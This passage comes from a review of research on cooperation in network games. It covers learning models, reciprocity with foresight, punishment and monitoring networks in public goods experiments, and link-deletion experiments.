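Reinforcement learning can reproduce the exception even though players pay no attention to anyone else's choices or earnings. In Ezaki and Masuda's simulations, each player has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration A, the payoff they hope for. After a round that earned r per neighbour, the player calculates a stimulus s, which lies between −1 and 1:

$$s = \tanh[\beta(r - A)]$$

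β sets how sensitive players are to their earnings. After a player cooperates, p rises by (1 − p)s if s is positive and falls by p|s| if s is negative. After a defection, the probability of defecting changes in the same way. Players also make the opposite choice by mistake 5 per cent of the time.

Ezaki and Masuda set the cost of cooperating (c) at 1, the payoff a player aspires to (A) at 1, the sensitivity of learning (β) at 0.2 and the starting probability of cooperating (p) at 0.8. If the benefit of cooperation (b) is 6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour out of two earns 3 − 1 = 2 per neighbour. This is more than A, so p rises from 0.80 to 0.84. If b is 2, the same player earns 0, which is less than A, and p falls to 0.64. In 1,000 simulated games of 50 rounds on a ring of 100 players, fixed neighbours raised cooperation when b/c was 6 but not when it was 2.

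Fixed neighbours increase cooperation because the effects of a player's cooperation come back to that player. Helping a neighbour who also cooperated makes that neighbour more satisfied with cooperating, and so more likely to help in the next round. If the neighbours are shuffled, someone else receives that help. Players in effect reciprocate without intending to. Assortment was generally positive wherever fixed neighbours increased cooperation.

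Cimini and Sánchez (2014) concluded in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* that networks do not promote cooperation under update rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs. Ezaki and Masuda's result limits this generalisation, because their learners also ignore neighbours' payoffs but can still cooperate more on a fixed network.

However, the simulations do not establish a threshold at b/c = k, because they covered only ratios of 2 and 6. In this model, one cooperating neighbour satisfies a cooperator if b/k − c > A, where A is the payoff players aspire to. This condition becomes b/c > k if A = 0, the payoff from universal defection, and b/c > 2k if A = 1 and c = 1. Ezaki and Masuda also varied the aspiration and the error rate, and at a ratio of 2 the benefit of fixed neighbours was small throughout.

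### Reciprocity among players who look ahead

In *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, Fabio Dercole, Fabio Della Rossa and Carlo Piccardi show how copying a successful neighbour can lower a player's payoff. Suppose a square of four cooperators sits on a lattice of defectors, with c = 1 and b = 5. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 10 − 4 = 6, while a defector next to the square earns 5. If that defector copies the cooperators, it still has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 5 − 4 = 1.

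Their simulated players reciprocate and plan instead. Cooperators stop playing with a neighbour who exploits them, then try again after a random number of rounds. From time to time, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, depending on which it expects to earn more over the next few rounds.

Suppose k_C of a player's k neighbours cooperate, and let P be the long-run chance that a cooperator plays with a persistent defector in a given round. Over a long horizon, a cooperator earns k_C(b − c) − (k − k_C)Pc per round. A defector earns k_C Pb, because cooperators mostly refuse to play. Cooperating is better if

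$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{k}{k_C}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If cooperators never refuse to play, P is 1 and no ratio is high enough. Players who look only one round ahead also defect. Cooperation therefore requires both reciprocity and foresight.

Dercole and colleagues describe this as rediscovering the same simple rule, but the numbers differ. In their main simulations, players reconsider in 5 per cent of rounds, which makes P about 0.20. A player with one cooperating neighbour then needs a ratio of about 1.5 if it has two neighbours in total, 2.0 if it has four and 3.1 if it has eight. Shorter horizons raise these thresholds. The required ratio increases with the number of neighbours, as in the imitation model, but it need not be close to k.

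The two models also make different predictions about hubs. A hub with one cooperating neighbour needs a very high ratio to cooperate, so unequal numbers of neighbours usually make cooperation harder in this model. The inequality helps if the hubs cooperate from the start, because a cooperating hub encourages its less connected neighbours to cooperate. This prediction fits the high-school experiment better than the early imitation models do, since a scale-free network did not raise cooperation there.

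*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of theory and experiments, concludes that the effect of a network depends on how individuals update their behaviour. But under several quite different kinds of updating, cooperation does better when benefits are high and neighbours are few. If b/c > k correctly predicts cooperation in an experiment, that is therefore little evidence that people imitate.

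### Separate choices for each neighbour

Experiments usually make players choose one action for all their neighbours, and reciprocity should work better when they can choose separately for each. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022) explains that the restriction is used because separate choices would turn the network game into a collection of independent two-person games.

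*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018), by David Melamed, Ashley Harrell and Brent Simpson, reports an online experiment with 2,675 participants. In some treatments, players chose separately for each partner, and cooperation was then as high on fixed networks as on networks where players could change their links. According to Ohio State University, the games had 16 rounds and about 25 players, and a player who gave up 50 units provided 100 to a partner.

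The benefit-to-cost ratio was 2. Anyone in a triangle has at least two neighbours, so players in this experiment's triangles could not satisfy the rule b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours. Separate choices for each neighbour therefore supported cooperation where the rule predicts it will fail. This is good evidence for reciprocity but little evidence about structure, because separate choices remove much of the connection between a player's relationships.

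Melamed and colleagues also found that the initial clustering of a fixed network predicted how much people cooperated. Suri and Watts, by contrast, found no significant difference in cooperation between clustered and unclustered networks. The results may conflict because Suri and Watts's games were short and players knew when they would end. Low returns cannot explain the conflict, because the benefit-to-cost ratio in Suri and Watts's games was above 2.

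Letting people choose separately for each partner does not always make fixed networks as cooperative as changeable ones. In the earlier *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (2011), Katrin Fehl, Daniel van der Post and Dirk Semmann had people play an independent repeated game with each partner. Cooperation was still higher when players could break links.

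### Follow-ups to the 2014 experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated Rand and colleagues' full design of nine combinations. The closest follow-up with people is the Chinese experiment by Li and colleagues, which also tested a fixed ring with four neighbours. The median player cooperated in 9 per cent of rounds with four fixed neighbours, compared with 38 per cent with two. Because b/c was 2 in both treatments, b/c > k held in neither and cannot explain the difference. Reciprocity can explain it, because cooperation is riskier with more partners. But each treatment had only two games, so part of the gap could be due to differences between the groups of people.

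This result may also be closer to Rand and colleagues' findings than it seems. In their unfavourable combinations, cooperation had fallen to about 36 per cent when the game ended after 15 rounds. Li and colleagues' players played 50 rounds, and cooperation with two fixed neighbours settled at a similar level. If the online game had lasted longer, cooperation might have levelled off in some of the combinations that Rand and colleagues counted as failures.

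In 2024, Han, Battu and colleagues made the comparison using language-model agents instead of people. Fixed networks did not stabilise cooperation among the agents, which cooperated more in well-mixed groups. The experiment tests whether the rule extends to other kinds of players, but provides no evidence about why people cooperate with fixed neighbours.

A direct test of the competing explanations would compare rings with separate cliques of three. Everyone has two neighbours in both, so the payoffs and the cost of each decision can be identical. At a ratio of 6, imitation predicts that cooperation will spread on a large ring and fail in the cliques. The break-even rule predicts no difference, and reciprocity predicts that cooperation will be at least as high in the cliques. Adding shuffled versions of both would show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the same partners.

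## Does structure matter when players can punish, monitor or cut ties?

In the experiments that found no effect of structure, the network determined whose choices affected whose earnings. Outside the laboratory, people also watch their neighbours, penalise them or stop dealing with them, and the network determines who can do this to whom. Several experimenters have imposed networks of this kind, mostly on groups of four playing a public goods game. Every contribution in these games benefits the whole group regardless of the links, which determine only who can see or punish whom.

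### Seeing what neighbours contribute

Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2010), in *An experimental analysis of team production in networks*, tested links that only let players see each other's contributions. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds. Each player had 50 points a round, and each point contributed paid half a point to all four members. Groups were arranged in a complete network, a circle, a line or a star with one player at the centre.

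In *The Vertical Cooperative*, Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2018) found that contributions differed significantly between networks. On average, the 144 participants contributed 47 per cent of their points on the complete network and 48 per cent on the star, but only 38 per cent on the circle and 32 per cent on the line. This does not contradict Suri and Watts's null result, because they gave everyone the same number of neighbours.

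Seeing more contributions may not explain the difference. Players knew their own earnings, which depended on the group's total, so someone on the circle who saw two contributions could work out the third. They had as much information as players on the complete network and still contributed less. Perhaps few people did the subtraction, or the difference may be partly due to chance, since each network had only eight to ten groups. In the first round, before anyone had seen a contribution, people on the star already gave 5.5 points more than people on the line, compared with 7.8 points more over the whole game. The instructions showed who would see whom, so the network may have influenced first choices, but this first-round difference was not significant (P = 0.093).

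### Punishing neighbours

The same groups then played 20 more rounds in which players could also punish their neighbours. Each punishment took away a tenth of the neighbour's earnings for that round and cost the punisher at least 2 points.

| Network | Groups | Contribution, seeing only | Contribution, with penalties | Earnings, seeing only | Earnings, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 23.6 | 38.5 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
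| Star | 8 | 23.9 | 35.9 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Circle | 9 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 68.9 | 62.0 |
| Line | 10 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 66.0 | 61.4 |

(Points per player per round.)

Contributions rose on every network, but earnings did not. Without punishment, average earnings would be 50 plus the average contribution, because each point contributed returns two points to the group. Punishment reduced earnings below this level by about 9 points per player on the star and by between 13 and 15 on the other networks. This loss was larger than the gain from extra contributions on the circle and the line, and equal to it on the complete network.

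Fatas and colleagues attribute the star's results to its central player's behaviour. Central players punished people who gave less than they did, but not people who gave more, and they did not punish more after being punished. The outer players raised their contributions after being punished. On the circle, people also punished neighbours who had given more than they had, and they retaliated. Keeping order was costly for central players, who earned 67 points a round compared with 80 for the outer players.

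This account of how people at the centre of a star behaved is tentative, because only eight people held that position. People contributed more on the star than on the circle or the line, but the difference was only marginally significant (P between 0.05 and 0.10). Even this significance level overstates the certainty, because the statistical model allowed for lasting differences between individuals but not between groups. The evidence that people contributed more on the complete network than on the circle or the line is stronger.

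### Separating punishment from information

Links in that experiment determined both whom players could see and whom they could punish. Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues (2014), in *Incomplete punishment networks in public goods games*, let everyone see everything and varied only who could punish whom. They ran 84 groups of four for 20 rounds in the United States and Britain. Players had 10 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and each contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four members. Players could then spend more tokens on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target.

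| Who can punish whom | Groups | Contributed (out of 40) | Spent on punishment | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 12.5 | – | 71.5 |
| Everyone | 17 | 26.0 | 2.5 | 69.5 |
| Two separate pairs | 14 | 14.9 | 1.2 | 68.4 |
| Three players, not the fourth | 15 | 19.9 | 2.3 | 66.8 |
| Two separate pairs, higher limit | 12 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 67.3 |
| Three players, not the fourth, higher limit | 11 | 23.7 | 1.7 | 71.3 |

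(Tokens per group per round.)

In the experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues, contributions depended on who could punish whom. People contributed more than in groups without punishment when everyone could punish everyone (P = 0.0006) and when three of the four members could punish one another (P = 0.019). Allowing punishment only within separate pairs made no significant difference (P = 0.83). The researchers counted each group as one observation, so their results do not have the problem that weakens Cassar's.

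Larger penalties did not significantly raise contributions in the pairs. Someone who contributes all 10 tokens gets 4 back, so keeping them gains 6. In the original pairs, a partner could take away at most 6, which would only cancel that gain. To test whether this limit was too low, Leibbrandt and colleagues raised it to 18, the same as all three others together could take in the complete network. Contributions rose by only 2 tokens (P = 0.50). They remained well below those in the complete network, although that difference was only marginally significant (P = 0.069).

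One possible reason is that players in pairs reacted to three people but could punish only their partner. They reduced their contributions when they had given more than their partner, and by about as much when they had given more than the other pair. Free-riding in one pair could therefore lower contributions in the other.

The player whom nobody could punish contributed 3.9 tokens a round, compared with 5.9 for the other three members, and earned about 30 per cent more. The other three still contributed nearly as much as people in the complete network, who gave 6.5.

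Leibbrandt and colleagues found no reliable difference in earnings between any of the punishment networks and the groups without punishment. Each extra token contributed gains the group 0.6 tokens, while each token spent on punishment loses it 4, the token spent and 3 taken from the target. Groups in which everyone could punish gained about 8 tokens a round from higher contributions but lost about 10 to punishment.

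### When groups keep changing

People in stable groups can build reputations and take revenge. To limit both, Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2010) formed new groups of four before each of the 15 rounds in *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments*. Each of the 264 participants kept the same position on one of eight networks throughout. Links determined who could see and punish whom, and some ran in only one direction, so A could punish B but not the other way around.

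Contributions depended on whether a chain of links led from every player to every other. In the four networks with such chains, people contributed about 5 tokens more out of 25 than in the other four, after allowing for the number and direction of links. More links did not reliably mean higher contributions. People contributed 56 per cent of their tokens on the complete network, where each player had three potential punishers, and 60 per cent on a one-way circle, where each player could punish only the next one along.

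People also behaved differently in positions that looked the same locally. The table covers players who could punish exactly one person and be punished by exactly one person.

| Network | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| One-way circle of four | 60% |
| Outer position on a star | 49% |
| One-way circle of three, with a fourth player isolated | 38% |
| Middle of a one-way line | 27% |

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people contribute less when they know that someone in the group cannot be punished. Each of their four networks without a complete chain had exactly one such player, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of that player from the effect of lacking a chain. Leibbrandt and colleagues' results help to separate the two. When their network consisted of two pairs, everyone could be punished but no chain connected the pairs, and contributions were low. Contributions held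 up better when three players were linked and one could not be punished. This suggests that the lack of a chain matters more, although Leibbrandt and colleagues kept groups together and let everyone see all contributions.

Some changes in structure affected punishment and earnings without significantly changing contributions. People contributed about as much on the complete network as on a two-way circle, but they imposed smaller penalties and so earned more. Carpenter and colleagues think people punished less on the complete network because they could not tell how much others would punish. On a circle of three plus one isolated player, people punished more when the links ran one way than when they ran both ways, and so earned less, but they did not contribute reliably more.

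The evidence for small differences between these networks is weak. Carpenter and colleagues ran only 14 sessions for eight networks, fewer than two each on average, and people in the same session were repeatedly regrouped, so their choices were not independent. The difference between 60 and 27 per cent is more convincing than that between 60 and 56, but it needs to be replicated.

The star was the least cooperative of the four networks with a complete chain, but in Fatas and colleagues' experiment it rivalled the complete network. Fatas and colleagues attribute this difference to the changing groups. A central player who meets the same three people every round can benefit later from disciplining them, but if the people change each round, that benefit goes to others.

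### A collaborative norm on simple networks

Structure can also matter because it changes what a selfish player should do. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, studied a game in which each player chooses an effort between 0 and 100, and effort pays better when neighbours work hard too. Player i's payoff is

$$u_i = \alpha e_i - \frac{\beta}{2}e_i^2 + \lambda e_i\sum_{j} e_j$$

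Here e_i is the player's own effort and the sum runs over the player's neighbours. The first two terms are the benefit and cost of working alone, and λ measures how much neighbours' efforts add.

Suppose α = 24, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, and everyone has two neighbours on a circle. The best effort for a selfish player is 24 plus a tenth of the neighbours' total effort. If everyone follows this rule, effort settles at 30 and each player earns 450. If everyone chose 40 instead, each would earn 480. But a player whose neighbours both choose 40 can earn 512 by choosing 32, so the better outcome is unstable.

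This is the same kind of temptation as in a social dilemma, but unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, no single choice is always best. The best effort rises with the neighbours' efforts and depends on the player's position. On Gallo and Yan's largest network, it ranges from 33 to 78 in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing effort alone. So even entirely selfish people should behave differently on different networks. Cooperation means exerting more effort than in equilibrium, which Gallo and Yan call a collaborative norm.

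In the experiment, 234 people recruited online played 40 rounds on one of four networks, each moving to a random position every round. On a circle of nine players, average effort settled between the equilibrium and the most efficient level. On a wheel of nine, which adds a central player to a ring, average effort was closer to the equilibrium but above it. On irregular networks of 15 and 21 players, average effort in every type of position was statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium.

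Gallo and Yan attribute the loss of the norm to irregularity, which makes it harder to agree on what each person should do. Players on the circle can follow the same rule every round because the same effort is appropriate in every position, while on an irregular network the right effort changes whenever they move. This explanation is plausible, but the irregular networks were also larger, and larger groups may be harder to coordinate on any network. Testing a circle of 21 players would separate the two explanations.

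People on the largest network seem to have used a simple rule based on their number of neighbours. The player in the centre had two neighbours but an equilibrium effort of 33, the same as players with only one. The other players with two neighbours had an equilibrium effort of 38, and people in the centre worked about as hard as they did. Close agreement with the theory therefore doesn't mean that people worked out how the whole network affected them.

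### Losing one link and then another

Players in all these experiments kept their links whatever they did. In a theory by Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012), people occasionally need favours from their neighbours, and anyone who refuses a favour permanently loses the link to that neighbour. Doing a favour reduces the giver's payoff by c. Each link is worth b to each of the two people it joins, counting all the favours they can expect to exchange in future.

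Gallo and colleagues tested the case where 2b > c > b, using b = 100 and c = 110. Refusing a favour saves 110, which is more than a single link is worth, so two people linked only to each other cannot sustain cooperation.

With a third person, A, B and C can form a triangle. If A refuses B a favour, their link disappears and each has only a link to C. A link is worth 100 and a favour costs 110, so when C next asks either of them for help, that person refuses too. The two people who are still linked then have only that link, so whichever of them is asked next also refuses. A saves 110 but loses two links worth 200 in total. A foresees this and does the favour. The same reasoning applies to any single ring, because breaking one link leaves two people with one link each, and further refusals then break the remaining links.

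The theory predicts that cooperation will survive only on networks where every refusal eventually makes the refuser lose enough links, in this case at least two. Several triangles that share one central player meet this condition, for example, because a refusal destroys one triangle and the refuser loses two links, while the other triangles remain intact.

In the experiment, 225 students in Singapore played a simplified version. The computer picked one player at a time, who could delete a link for 110 points or keep all their links. Each link that survived to the end earned both players 100 points. In a triangle, the first player to delete a link usually earns 110 points, instead of the 200 they would earn if everyone kept their links. Occasionally that player can delete their second link too, and earns 220. If a player with two equally bad links chooses between them at random, this happens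 a quarter of the time, so deleting first earns 137.5 points on average, still much less than 200.

Students first played on two networks, then practised against computer players who always followed the theory, and then played three more games with one another. Before the practice, the type of network made no significant difference to whether students deleted links. Selfishness, measured by whether students had kept all the money when asked to share some with a stranger, did predict deletion. After the practice, the odds of deleting a link were about 72 per cent lower on networks where the theory predicts cooperation, and selfishness no longer predicted deletion.

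Everyone had the same practice, so the change could come from learning the consequences while playing against the computer or from playing more games. The comparison also classifies each decision by the network as it stood at that moment, so a ring that has lost a link counts as a network where cooperation should fail. Some of the difference may therefore reflect people responding to an earlier deletion.

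The theory also did less well than the overall result suggests. After practice, people were much less likely to delete links on single rings of three, four or five. But on triangles joined at a central player, where the theory says cooperation should survive, they deleted links about as readily as on networks where it predicts failure (P = 0.44). Gallo and colleagues attribute this to how hard the consequences are to foresee. One deletion on a single ring destroys everything, whereas on joined triangles players have to work out where the damage will stop.

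### Networks that players can change

Cooperation is usually higher when players can form new links as well as cut old ones. In a 2011 experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, described by Choi and colleagues, cooperation stayed at about 60 per cent when players could update 30 per cent of links each round. It was significantly lower when the network was fixed, when neighbours changed at random, or when players could update only 10 per cent of links. Wang, Suri and Watts found similar benefits from letting players update their links in a 2012 study.

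These experiments show the effect of being able to choose neighbours, not the effect of a network's shape. Players can drop one defector without harming anyone else, and defectors who want new partners have a reason to start cooperating. Choi and colleagues report that in another experiment where players could choose their links, by Edoardo Gallo and Chang Yan, cooperation was higher in denser and more clustered networks. But this may be because cooperative people attract and keep more links.
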